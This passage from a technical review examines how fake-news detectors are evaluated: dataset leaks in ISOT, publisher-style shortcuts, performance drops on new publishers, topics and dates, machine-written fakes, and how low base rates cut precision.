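A shared dataset also makes it possible to compare designs. On LIAR, Roy and colleagues could compare their results with earlier ones: 27.4 per cent for Wang's network, 41.5 per cent for a later one with an LSTM, and 44.9 per cent for their own combination of a BiLSTM and a convolutional network. Journals and conferences expect a new method to improve on earlier ones, and higher accuracy on the same dataset is the simplest way to show that it does. A researcher who put the same effort into better labels would probably get a lower accuracy, which is harder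 to present as progress.

Such comparisons do have uses. If two networks train and are tested on the same articles and one makes 163 fewer errors, its design suits that material better. Bahad and colleagues had good grounds for preferring gated networks to plain ones on their first dataset. Benchmarks are also an easy way to find faults. Their plain network scored 99.7 per cent on its training articles and 78.2 per cent on the test articles, a clear sign of memorising. A detector that fails on a benchmark with obvious clues is unlikely to do better on harder material, so a low score can rule out a design before anyone runs a more demanding test.

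A high score could also be enough for someone who wants to sort the rest of an archive from the same publishers and years. But most reports of 99 per cent accuracy aim at broader use. The abstract of *A Regularized LSTM Method for Detecting Fake News Articles*, for example, presents its networks as a reliable method for real-world use, but the only evidence it gives is accuracy on one dataset. Supporting that claim requires tests on other datasets, which a later section covers.

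### Newer designs, same kind of test

The move from recurrent networks to transformers has changed the detectors more than the way researchers test them. In January 2025, Keele University advertised "near-perfect accuracy" in *AI-powered tool developed by Keele scientists can detect fake news* and said the researchers hoped eventually to produce a model that is 100 per cent accurate. On a benchmark that labels articles by publisher, a model would have to call accurate articles fake whenever a flagged website had published them to get a perfect score.

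Two announcements from India in late 2026 follow the same pattern. *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高* (刘, 2026), an October report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a transformer-based detector from the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation, where Varalakshmi and Ashok Kumar also work. An algorithm modelled on how hunters pursue deer adjusts the detector's settings automatically. It was over 98 per cent accurate on two datasets. The team has not yet tested it on real social-media content, where it plans to find out whether the detector can separate deceptive items from legitimate reports that closely resemble them. The examples of the altered console price and the reversed *New York Times* statements showed that this is the hard part of the task.

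In November, Gautam's *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News* described a detector by Prabin Kumar Panigrahi and Himanshu Rai of the Indian Institute of Management Indore. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to turn text into numbers and a second network to classify them. Two more algorithms choose the settings. On WELFake, a dataset of 35,028 real and 37,067 fake items, the detector reached 79 per cent accuracy and did better than the LSTM, the GRU and the plain recurrent network that Panigrahi and Rai trained for comparison.

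This result is hard to reconcile with the 99 per cent that Khan and colleagues report on the same dataset for a network that includes an LSTM. The 20-point gap corresponds to more than 14,000 of WELFake's items. Unlike LIAR, WELFake comes as a single file with no fixed test set, so each team makes its own split. Teams may also differ in how they clean the text, how much of each article they use and how carefully they tune the networks they compare against. A detector that scores 79 per cent can evidently be reported as better than an LSTM on WELFake, so two figures are not comparable just because they come from the same dataset.

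The 79 per cent figure may still be the more informative of the two. Gautam also reports 79.33 per cent precision, 78.83 per cent recall and an F1 of 78.71 per cent. The F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and recall, but this one is below both, so the figures are probably averages over the fake and real classes. If so, they do not show what share of the fakes the detector caught.

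### What 98 per cent accuracy means for missed fakes

刘 explained the October result by adding that the detector would miss only one or two fake items in every 100 news items. Accuracy does not support this reading, because it combines two kinds of error. If p is the share of fakes in the test set, then:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give the same accuracy. In a test set of 1,000 items, 98 per cent accuracy means 20 errors, but these can fall in different places:

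| Test set | Fakes missed | Real items flagged | Share of fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fake, 500 real | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 500 fake, 500 real | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| 500 fake, 500 real | 20 | 0 | 4% |
| 100 fake, 900 real | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 20 fake, 980 real | 20 | 0 | 100% |

At 98 per cent accuracy, the detector therefore misses at most two fakes per 100 items in the test set, and it may miss none. The last column of the table shows the share of fakes that get through, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The newspaper's version also leaves out false alarms, which are legitimate items that the detector labels fake. In the first row of the table, every error is a false alarm.

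A team can avoid the confusion by reporting both error rates. *Optimized Deep Learning Techniques for the Detection and Identification of Fake News* (S., Sivakumar and Kumari, 2025) does this for an LSTM that labels Twitter posts. It reports an accuracy of 99.24 per cent, a sensitivity (recall) of 98.67 per cent and a specificity (the share of real posts correctly left unflagged) of 99.2 per cent. If these figures are right, the detector missed 1.33 per cent of the fakes, nearly twice the 0.76 per cent that its accuracy might suggest.

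Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them, but the reported accuracy of 99.24 per cent is slightly above both. Rounding could explain this only if at least 97 per cent of the test posts were real. Otherwise, the figures must come from different test runs, or one of them is wrong.

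## What a score of 99 per cent measures

Even when a detector's 99 per cent score on ISOT is calculated correctly, the detector may have learned either what false reports have in common or how to recognise the publishers. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran a series of tests on ISOT to find out which explanation fits better.

### Why publisher style and truth are hard to separate

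Verma describes an article as a pair, d = (s, c). Here s is the publisher's style, including its formatting and editorial habits, and c is the content that bears on whether the article is true. Suppose, for simplicity, that Reuters publishes only true articles and the flagged websites publish only false ones. A detector could then follow a style rule ("flag anything that reads like a flagged website") or a truth rule ("flag anything false"):

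| Style | Content | In the dataset? | Style rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | true | yes | real | real |
| Flagged website | false | yes | fake | fake |
| Reuters | false | no | real | fake |
| Flagged website | true | no | fake | real |

The style rule and the truth rule give the same answer on every article in the dataset, and disagree only on combinations of style and truth that it does not contain. Both therefore score 100 per cent on a random split. They also produce the same training loss, so training does not push a network from the style rule towards the truth rule.

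Collecting more articles in the same way does not help, because it adds only true Reuters articles and false articles from flagged websites. A larger network can represent more complicated rules, but it still minimises the same loss on the same articles. The style rule is also easier to learn, because style shows in almost every sentence, whereas checking the truth often takes facts from outside the article, as with the $99 games console. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the dataset but has no bearing on whether the news is true.

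The ISOT labels favour style even more than this example does, because an accurate report on a flagged website is labelled fake. If a tenth of the 23,481 articles from those websites were accurate (an invented figure), a program that judged truth perfectly would get about 2,350 labels wrong and score 95 per cent, while one that recognised publishers perfectly would score 100. Training would therefore push a network away from judging truth.

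Telling the rules apart requires articles whose style does not predict their label, such as true and false reports from the same publisher. Verma suggests collecting retracted or corrected articles from a single outlet.

### Three leaks in ISOT

Verma used simple detectors because the aim was to measure the dataset rather than build a better program. Each calculates tf-idf values for up to 50,000 words and word pairs, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. The pairs are the only information these linear classifiers use about word order. When Verma shuffled the labels at random, the AUC fell to 0.497, about what guessing would give, so the high scores do not come from a fault in the test program.

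The audit first checked for leakage, which is information that gives away the label but would not be available or valid in use. ISOT has three obvious leaks.

- **Subject.** Every article comes with a subject. The Reuters articles have only two, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake articles have six others, such as "left-news" and "US_News". A classifier that received the subject and none of the text reached an F1 of 1.000.
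- **Agency name.** The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. It usually stands in the opening line, after the name of a city.
- **Duplicates.** ISOT contains 6,251 duplicate texts, nearly all of them fake. In an ordinary random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4 per cent) also occurred word for word in the training set, so a detector could label them from memory. Verma looked only for exact copies, and lightly edited ones would raise the share.

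Researchers can easily miss such leaks. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that ISOT texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removes the tag. But it judges the articles' subjects useless for separating fake from real, although its own list shows that the two classes have no subject in common.

Verma then removed the leaks and measured the effect with logistic regression, one of the linear classifiers:

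| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text | 0.9935 |
| Title and text, no duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, no "Reuters" | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, no duplicates and no "Reuters" | 0.9814 |

Closing all three leaks lowered F1 by only 1.2 points. The leaks are worth closing, but they don't explain why ISOT is so easy. The best of Verma's four linear classifiers still labelled 99.1 per cent of the 7,766 test articles correctly afterwards, making 68 errors. Training all four took less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

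### What remains after the clean-up

The high scores evidently depend on clues spread across much of the vocabulary, not on a few telltale words. Verma ranked single words by their weight in the classifier, deleted the strongest and retrained it. F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.960 without the top 100 words and to 0.926 without the top 1,000. Cleaning the text word by word would therefore not remove the clues.

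Among the strongest words, "said", weekday names and "factbox" pointed to the real class. They reflect the style of a news agency, which attributes statements and dates events by the day of the week. "Video", "watch", "featured image" and "Getty" (a photo agency) pointed to the fake class. These come from the layout of web pages and have little to do with whether a story is true. A false report written in agency style would also contain "said" and "Wednesday".

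The classifier also needed few examples, reaching an F1 of 0.933 with 543 training articles, 2 per cent of the full set. With 135 articles it reached only 0.680, barely above the 0.63 that a program would get by flagging every article. Fast learning is weaker evidence than the list of words, since some legitimate tasks are also easy to learn. But it seems unlikely that a program could learn to judge the truth of world news from a few hundred articles and no outside facts.

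Changing the classifier's input made little difference. Verma varied the number of words, the length of the word sequences and the weighting, and F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984. A vocabulary of 5,000 terms did slightly better than one of 175,000. With titles alone, F1 was still 0.927.

### New topics and later dates

With a random split, a shortcut works as well in the test as in training, so Verma also split ISOT by subject. The classifiers were trained on Reuters politics articles and fakes from three subjects, then tested on Reuters world news and fakes from the other three. On this split, the F1 of the best linear classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807.

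Much of this fall came from the smaller share of fakes among the new test articles, 12 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the random split. False alarms reduce precision more when there are fewer fakes to catch. To remove this effect, Verma repeatedly sampled the real articles so that fakes again made up 46 per cent, and F1 then averaged 0.943. Of the 18 points lost, about 14 were therefore due to the smaller share of fakes and about 5 to the detector doing worse on the new topics.

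Part of the problem was the decision threshold. Verma's figures imply that the share of real articles wrongly flagged rose from 0.6 to 5.5 per cent, while the detector still caught 95 per cent of the fakes. Real articles scored higher on the new topics, so the old threshold was too low. With the best threshold, F1 on those topics would have been 0.889 instead of 0.807. But finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the new topics, which a newsroom would not have when a story breaks.

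A better threshold cannot fix a ranking that places more real articles above fakes. Verma measured the ranking by average precision. For each fake, this measure takes the share of articles ranked at or above it that are fake, then averages those shares. It is 1 if all fakes rank above all real articles. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on the new topics, which Verma calls a genuine loss of 5.2 points.

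Average precision depends partly on the share of fakes, although Verma treats the two as independent. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the random split but 0.12 on the new topics. The chronological test, in which Verma trained the classifier on the earlier articles and tested it on the latest fifth, is a fairer comparison with the new topics because 11 per cent of its articles were fake. Average precision in that test was 0.996, about five points higher than on the new topics.

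In the chronological test, F1 was the same as in the random split once Verma had adjusted for the share of fakes. Reuters and the flagged websites kept their styles throughout the period, so the detector could still use the shortcut. A tester who checked an ISOT detector only on later articles from the same publishers would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

### A transformer on the same articles

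A random split of ISOT as distributed cannot show whether linear classifiers are too simple to learn anything deeper than style, because even simple detectors reach the maximum score. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports an accuracy of 1.000 for both linear classifiers and a large multilingual transformer.

Verma therefore trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, and compared it with the best linear classifier on the same articles and splits. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which gave it a slight advantage. The false-alarm rates below are derived from Verma's other figures. "Adjusted F1" is the F1 score when 46 per cent of the articles are fake.

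| Test | Detector | Fakes caught | Real articles flagged | F1 | Adjusted F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 98.8% | 0.6% | 0.991 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Later dates | Linear | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Later dates | DistilBERT | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| New topics | Linear | 95.0% | 5.5% | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
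| New topics | DistilBERT | 99.9% | 77% | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.871 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split and on later dates but much worse on new topics. On the new topics, it missed about one of about 1,300 fakes but flagged about 7,500 of the 9,700 real articles as fake. Here, too, a better threshold would have recovered much of the loss, raising F1 to 0.802. When Verma repeated the training from five random starting points, F1 on the new topics averaged 0.26, and average precision was below the linear classifier's every time.

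In the run shown in the table, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on the validation set and 0.26 on the test set. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, so the same clues worked on them. A developer who followed the usual procedure would have had no reason to doubt the detector.

Verma concludes that the larger model learned publisher style more sharply and so did worse when the style stopped being predictive. That explanation is incomplete, because all the real articles in the test came from Reuters, as they did in training, and a detector that relied only on Reuters style would have classified them as real. DistilBERT must also have relied on subject matter, probably because every real article it was trained on was about politics. Verma acknowledges that ISOT's subjects reflect topic, publication and time of collection together, and the test cannot separate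 their effects.

The comparison shows that a model with far greater capacity can fit the ISOT labels almost perfectly without learning a rule that works on other Reuters articles. It covers only one transformer with standard settings, so it doesn't show that larger models generally perform worse on new material.

### From ISOT to LIAR

For the last test, Verma trained all three detectors (two linear classifiers and DistilBERT) on the whole of the cleaned ISOT set and then ran them on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements. Verma counted LIAR's three lowest ratings as fake and the other three as real. The AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. None of the detectors was as accurate as labelling every statement real, which would have been right 56 per cent of the time.

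The near-random result fits the shortcut explanation, because LIAR's labels don't depend on the publisher. But LIAR's statements are far shorter than the ISOT articles, which average 415 words. Even a detector that had learned real signs of careful reporting, such as whether an article names its sources, would find few of them in a single sentence. The result therefore reflects a change in length and format as well as in source, as Verma says.

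Comparisons between full-length articles do not have this problem. In *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, Hoy and Koulouri tested detectors across ISOT and three other sets of political articles and found that accuracy dropped by around 50 per cent.

### What follows for recurrent networks

The argument about style and truth also applies to recurrent networks, which Verma did not test, because it depends on the labels and not on the type of detector. An LSTM receives the same words as the linear classifiers, along with their full order, so it can learn the same clues. If the agency name is still in the text, a BiLSTM is well placed to use it, because its backward half reads the opening of the article last.

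The reported scores provide no evidence that recurrent networks do more than count words on ISOT. *A Regularized LSTM Method for Detecting Fake News Articles*, which probably used this dataset, reports 98 per cent for its tuned LSTM. Verma's best linear classifier scored 99.1 per cent after the clean-up. The splits differ, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but a program that mostly counts words can clearly reach 98 per cent.

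It is harder to predict how much a recurrent network would lose on new topics, because the linear classifier and DistilBERT lost such different amounts. Nasir and colleagues ran the closest test on ISOT itself. They trained their network, which has convolutional and recurrent layers, on ISOT and tested it on another dataset. In their abstract they call the results of such tests "promising", but *Transforming Fake News* (2021) describes the same work as showing poor generalisation and signs of overfitting, or fitting the training data too closely.

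The collection in Przybyła's *Capturing the Style of Fake News* (2020) allows a clearer test. It contains 103,219 documents from 18 widely trusted news outlets and 205 websites that the fact-checkers at PolitiFact had listed as fake or impostor news sites. As in ISOT, the labels depend on the publisher, but each class contains many publishers, so researchers can train a detector on some of them and test it on others, which they call a source-disjoint split.

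Przybyła's recurrent detector was a BiLSTM that scored each sentence separately and averaged the scores over the document. This design was meant to make the network look for clues in every sentence instead of relying on an easy one, such as the name of the publisher. Przybyła compared it with three other detectors. One used word counts, another was a fine-tuned BERT, and a stylometric classifier used features such as sentence length, grammatical patterns and emotional vocabulary. The table gives the accuracy of each:

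| Detector | Random split | New topics | New publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |
| Word counts | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| Stylometric | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| BiLSTM | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |

The BiLSTM was the least accurate model on the random split but the most accurate on new publishers. Its error rate rose from 10.1 to 17.5 per cent, while BERT's rose from 0.2 to 20.4 per cent. Anyone who chose a detector by its accuracy on the random split would therefore have picked BERT over the model that did better on new publishers.

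These results support the main conclusion of Verma's audit but not all of its details. Models again lost their near-perfect scores when tested on new publishers. New topics made almost no difference, even for BERT. A likely reason is that Przybyła's training data covered many topics for both classes, whereas Verma's real training articles were all about politics. BERT also did better than word counts on new publishers, so greater capacity does not always make the problem worse.

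Recurrent networks may still rely on shortcuts. The BiLSTM lost more than seven points, and its smaller loss may come from averaging sentences rather than from recurrence. Even its score of 82.5 per cent measures how well it separates trusted from distrusted websites, although a style shared by many distrusted websites may be a more durable clue than one publisher's habits.

### How the evaluation changes the ranking

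Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, found similar reversals among published detectors. They tried to get the code for 17 detectors and obtained usable code for five. CSI is the LSTM-based network that processes posts and users, HOAX relies entirely on who shared which article, and BTC, NELA and RDEL use only the text.

Bozarth and Budak used two collections with labels for whole websites. Election-2016 has about 232,000 articles from 1,390 websites, and NELA-GT has about 304,000 from 130. They deleted about 4,100 names and phrases that identify news sites, then tested the detectors on random splits, on later articles and on websites absent from the training data.

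RDEL, a neural network that uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA-GT but only 0.72 on new websites. The publishers' names had been removed, but their writing habits remained. Bozarth and Budak give the example of the *New York Times*, which refers to the president as "Mr.". NELA, which measures style and emotional tone rather than individual words, had a smaller drop on Election-2016, from 0.80 to 0.73. CSI and HOAX, which rely less on text or don't use it at all, also had fairly stable AUCs.

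The dataset also mattered. On random splits, BTC had an AUC of 0.96 on NELA-GT and 0.78 on Election-2016. Almost all the articles in Election-2016 are about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, so a text-based detector probably has fewer differences in topic to use.

The ranking depended on the measure, even on the same test articles. On new websites in Election-2016, CSI came second of the five by AUC but fourth by F1. It had the highest precision and the lowest recall, so it flagged few articles, but a higher share of its flags were correct. Bozarth and Budak would choose it for decisions with serious consequences, such as banning a website from an advertising service, but not for a first search for suspicious websites.

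Overall scores also hid which credible websites were wrongly flagged most often. All five detectors wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative-leaning websites more often than articles from credible liberal-leaning ones, and four of the five wrongly flagged small credible websites more often than large ones. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the training data contained too few liberal-leaning fake websites. A detector relying on a shortcut would produce this pattern, because it would give a higher fake-news score to a credible website that resembled the fake ones in style or audience, whatever the website reported.

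HOAX had the highest F1 on new websites, at 0.42, but its false-positive rate was 40 percentage points higher for conservative-leaning mainstream sites than for liberal-leaning ones. With NELA, the gap was 10 points and F1 was 0.39. A developer who compared only F1 would choose HOAX, even though choosing NELA would remove most of the gap and lower F1 by only 0.03.

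## New publishers, topics and dates, and the rarity of fake news

### New publishers

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured how accurate a detector can be on a random split just by recognising publishers. They randomly shuffled the labels among the publishers in the 2018 edition of the NELA-GT news collection, so that the labels had nothing to do with reliability. RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, still labelled 95.0 per cent of the articles correctly on a random split, compared with 96.9 per cent with the genuine labels. A model can succeed on the shuffled labels only by recognising the publisher, so the same skill could account for nearly all of RoBERTa's score on the genuine ones.

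Zhou and colleagues then went back to the genuine labels and made a source-disjoint split, with different publishers for training and evaluation. Half the articles in each part were unreliable, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | Input | Random split | New publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Title | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Title | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| RoBERTa | Title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% |

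The figures for new publishers are averages over five random splits. On the full articles, RoBERTa's accuracy was above 90 per cent in the best split and below 60 per cent in the worst, so a single test on new publishers can overstate or understate accuracy.

Much of this variation seems to depend on which publishers resemble each other. For each new publisher, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest training publisher with the opposite label and divided it by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. The ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten publishers that RoBERTa classified most accurately and 5.8 for the ten it classified least accurately. The researchers expect newly founded unreliable websites to differ from older ones, which would put accuracy in practice towards the lower end of the range.

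Taking a majority vote over all of a publisher's articles raised accuracy to 85.1 per cent, but giving every publisher the more common label would have scored 69.3 per cent. The vote also worked less well for websites with fewer than 100 articles, so it is likely to be less accurate for new websites, which have few articles.

Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, found a smaller drop in performance on new publishers. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used 197 measurements of each article, such as the number of quotations, the reading difficulty and the share of emotional words. One measurement, whether the publisher had a Wikipedia page, did not come from the text. They took 16 mainstream and 16 unreliable publishers, left ten of the 32 out of training, and repeated this 50 times with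 different choices. The AUC was 0.94 on publishers included in training and averaged 0.86 on those left out.

The fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, which Horne and colleagues call minimal, more than doubles the share of fake-real pairs that the detector ranks the wrong way round, from about 6 to 14 per cent. The results also varied widely with the choice of publishers, from about 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. The average loss was probably modest because most of the measurements don't depend on particular names or topics. Przybyła's stylometric classifier held up better than word counts in a similar test.

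Neither team tested a recurrent network. The best evidence of how one would perform is still Przybyła's BiLSTM, which lost about seven points on new publishers.

### New datasets

Moving to another dataset usually changes the publishers, topics, text length and meaning of "fake" all at once. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained twelve detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on all five. Six were transformers, six were older methods such as decision trees, and none was recurrent. The datasets were ISOT, a two-class version of LIAR, a Kaggle collection, a set of COVID-19 stories, and FakeNewsNet, which consists mostly of celebrity stories rated by the website GossipCop. The detectors received only titles or single statements.

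When models were tested on the dataset they were trained on, the transformers did best, with up to 99.9 per cent accuracy on ISOT and 69.7 per cent on LIAR. On other datasets, even the two that transferred best mostly had an F1 score near 50 out of 100.

Iceland concludes that the older methods transfer better. The main example is AdaBoost, which here combines 50 simple rules about single words. Whether it was trained on ISOT, LIAR or the Kaggle set, it had an F1 of at least 74.8 on both FakeNewsNet and the COVID-19 stories. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iceland apparently calculates F1 for the real class, and most items in both datasets are real. A program that always answered "real" would score about 86 on FakeNewsNet and 80 on the COVID-19 stories. AdaBoost may well have done something similar, since only 12 to 26 per cent of the titles contained any of the words in its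 rules.

An earlier experiment by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues helps show which change lowers accuracy. They used one collection of 480 short items on six topics, half of them real and half invented by paid writers who had each read a real item, and another of 200 celebrity articles from the web. A linear classifier with all their linguistic features scored 74 per cent on the short items and 73 per cent on the celebrity articles when it was trained and tested on the same collection. When trained on the celebrity articles, it scored 56 per cent on the short items. When trained on the short items, it scored 51 per cent on the celebrity articles because it labelled almost all of them real.

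The useful clues differed between the collections. A classifier using only measures of reading difficulty was 78 per cent accurate on the short items but 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing, on the celebrity articles.

Testing on a new topic from the same collection did not lower accuracy. When the classifier was trained on five of the six topics and tested on the remaining one, it scored between 75 and 85 per cent, with an average of 80, compared with 74 per cent in ordinary cross-validation. Each topic had only 80 items, so any single score could be off by about nine points. One possible reason for the higher average is that each fake was a rewritten version of a real item. A random split can put the real version in the training set and the fake one in the test set, where the shared names and vocabulary point to the wrong label. Leaving out a whole topic keeps the two versions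 together. The paid writers also had the same instructions for every topic, so they presumably left similar traces in sports and political stories.

### Later dates

Horne and colleagues describe change over time with a standard formula from machine learning. If x is an article and y its label, then at time t:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(y | x) × p_t(x)

The factor p_t(x) is how common each kind of article is, and it changes whenever new people and events enter the news. The factor p_t(y | x) is the probability that an article of a given kind is fake, and it changes if, for example, an unreliable website begins to publish proper reporting. Horne and colleagues expect p_t(x) to change more often than p_t(y | x) in news.

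To measure the effect, they trained their random forest on two weeks of articles from February 2018 and tested it every week until early November on articles from the same publishers. After 38 weeks, the AUC had fallen from 0.94 to 0.87 for separating unreliable from mainstream publishers, and from 0.87 to 0.83 for separating hyperpartisan from mainstream ones. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on articles from 2018, tested it on each month of 2019, and found no clear link between accuracy and the length of time between the training and test articles. Both results are consistent with Verma's chronological test on ISOT, in which testing on later articles made almost no difference.

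Results on rumour datasets are very different. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared random and chronological splits on four collections of social-media posts, using detectors that label each post as a rumour or not. For the chronological splits, they trained on the earliest 70 per cent of posts, validated on the next 10 per cent and tested on the latest 20 per cent. In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts came from separate periods, so each class had to be sorted by date separately. On a random split of these two datasets, a detector can therefore infer a post's label from any word that reveals its date. The table shows macro F1.

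| Dataset | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, later posts | BERT, random | BERT, later posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter 16 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 80.9 | 63.9 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Part of the explanation is that people copy rumours from each other within a few days, so a random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set. Near-copies of training posts made up 14 to 30 per cent of the random test sets but only 2 to 7 per cent of the chronological ones.

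However, Mu and colleagues' counts show that near-copies cannot be the main cause. On the random split of Twitter 15, BERT labelled all 35 near-copies correctly, but it also labelled 102 of the other 114 posts correctly, or 89 per cent. On the chronological split, it labelled 57 per cent of posts correctly. Most of the random split's advantage must therefore come from looser similarities, such as different posts about the same event.

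This suggests why the studies disagree. In NELA-GT and ISOT, articles are labelled by publisher, and a publisher's habits last for years. In the rumour datasets, the labels apply to stories that people soon stop discussing, and there is often no publisher whose style a detector could learn. A detector trained on posts about a rumour concerning the actor Paul Walker's death can recognise more posts about it, but this helps little with next year's rumours. A later test date therefore matters much more when labels depend on passing stories and their vocabulary than when the publishers stay the same. Dataset size may also matter, since the largest losses were on the two smallest datasets, whose test sets had about 150 and 80 posts.

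*Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a detector that was about 90 per cent accurate on news from the training period and about 70 per cent accurate on news from a different period. Silva and Almeida (2021) warn that studies which ignore dates can overestimate accuracy. They recommend testing detectors that keep learning as new articles arrive.

A model may also score poorly on the latest items because they happen to be harder. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) checks for this by adding a backward split, with the newest rumours for training and the oldest for testing. If accuracy falls in both directions, the difficulty of recent rumours cannot fully explain the drop. *Drift Happens* (2026), which does not deal with news, extends the idea by training a model up to each of many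 cut-off dates and testing it on other periods. It then averages all results with the same distance in time, so that no single hard period can dominate the result.

Another approach is to keep updating the test, as *LiveFact* (2026) does with its benchmark for language models that judge claims against evidence. Its results for December 2025 closely matched those for November, so the benchmark is stable from one month to the next. However, a month is too short to show how detectors' accuracy changes over time.

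### Machine-written fakes

A change of author can disrupt a detector as much as a change of publisher. For *MegaFake*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024) used two language models, GLM and Llama, to produce new versions of articles from FakeNewsNet. For the fake class, the models changed facts in real articles, blended real stories with fake ones, restyled articles and wrote new stories from short messages. For the legitimate class, they polished and summarised real news. The dataset contains about 129,000 fake and 42,000 legitimate items.

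Wang and colleagues trained six BERT-type transformers on human-written news and tested them on the machine-written versions, then did the reverse. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Source of the articles | Trained on human, tested on machine | Trained on machine, tested on human |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 47–49% | 50–52% |
| PolitiFact (politics) | 48–57% | 52–54% |

When training and test items came from the same mixture of human and machine writing, five of the six transformers scored between 89 and 95 per cent. That test was easier because about three-quarters of its items had the same label, but the gap is still large.

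One possible explanation is that the human-written and machine-written fakes differ in style. The human-written fakes averaged 15 words per sentence and 5.4 per cent emotional words, while the machine-written ones averaged 23 words and 2.1 per cent. A detector that relies on short, emotional sentences will find few of them in machine-written fakes.

The labels also changed, though. Wang and colleagues label an accurate article fake if a model has rewritten it in a sensational tone, even when the content stays the same. The original article has the label "real" in FakeNewsNet. Some apparent failures therefore reflect different definitions of "fake", and the results cannot show how many.

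In a smaller test, Iceland used Grover, an older language model, to write new titles for the fake stories in ISOT. The six transformers caught only 47 to 60 per cent of them, while the older methods caught 47 to 89 per cent. The test contained no real titles, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent, and a high score is not evidence that a detector can tell fake titles from real ones.

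Wang and colleagues, Iceland, and Mu and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, so their results do not show how much an LSTM's performance would drop. There is little reason to expect an LSTM to avoid the drop, since it learns from the same words and labels.

### When fakes are rare

A detector that stays just as accurate on new material may still encounter a far lower share of fake news in use than in a benchmark. About half of the articles in ISOT are fake, as are a third of the claims in the December edition of LiveFact. The share in a real stream of news, known as the base rate, depends on the platform and on the definition of fake news, so the figure of one in 100 used here is only an assumption.

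Suppose a detector receives 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake. It catches 99 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real items. It therefore flags 99 fakes and 99 real items, and its precision is 50 per cent. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real items instead, it raises 495 false alarms, and its precision falls to 99 / 594, or about 17 per cent.

The general formula, with π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, is:

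precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

With recall fixed at 99 per cent, this gives:

| Share of fakes in the stream | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

To reach 90 per cent precision at a base rate of 1 per cent, the detector could raise no more than 11 false alarms among the 9,900 real items. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, because the detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is still 99 per cent accurate.

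Distribution shift lowers precision more when fake news is rare, because even a small rise in the false-positive rate then causes many real items to be flagged as fake. On new topics, the false-positive rate of Verma's linear classifier rose from 0.6 to 5.5 per cent. If 1 per cent of items were fake, this rise would cut its precision from about 62 to 15 per cent.

The probability that a detector assigns to each item also depends on the share of fake articles in its training data. In an earlier example, a headline received a 0.82 probability of being fake, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. If half the training articles were fake but only one in 100 is fake in use, dividing the odds by 99 gives a corrected probability of about 4 per cent. This assumes that the original probability was right for the training data and that only the share of fakes has changed.

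A fake article that a detector misses harms the readers who believe it and anyone it defames. When a detector wrongly flags an accurate article, the publisher may lose readers or advertising, and some readers never get to see the article. Bozarth and Budak's results suggest that small credible websites would receive more than their share of these false alarms.

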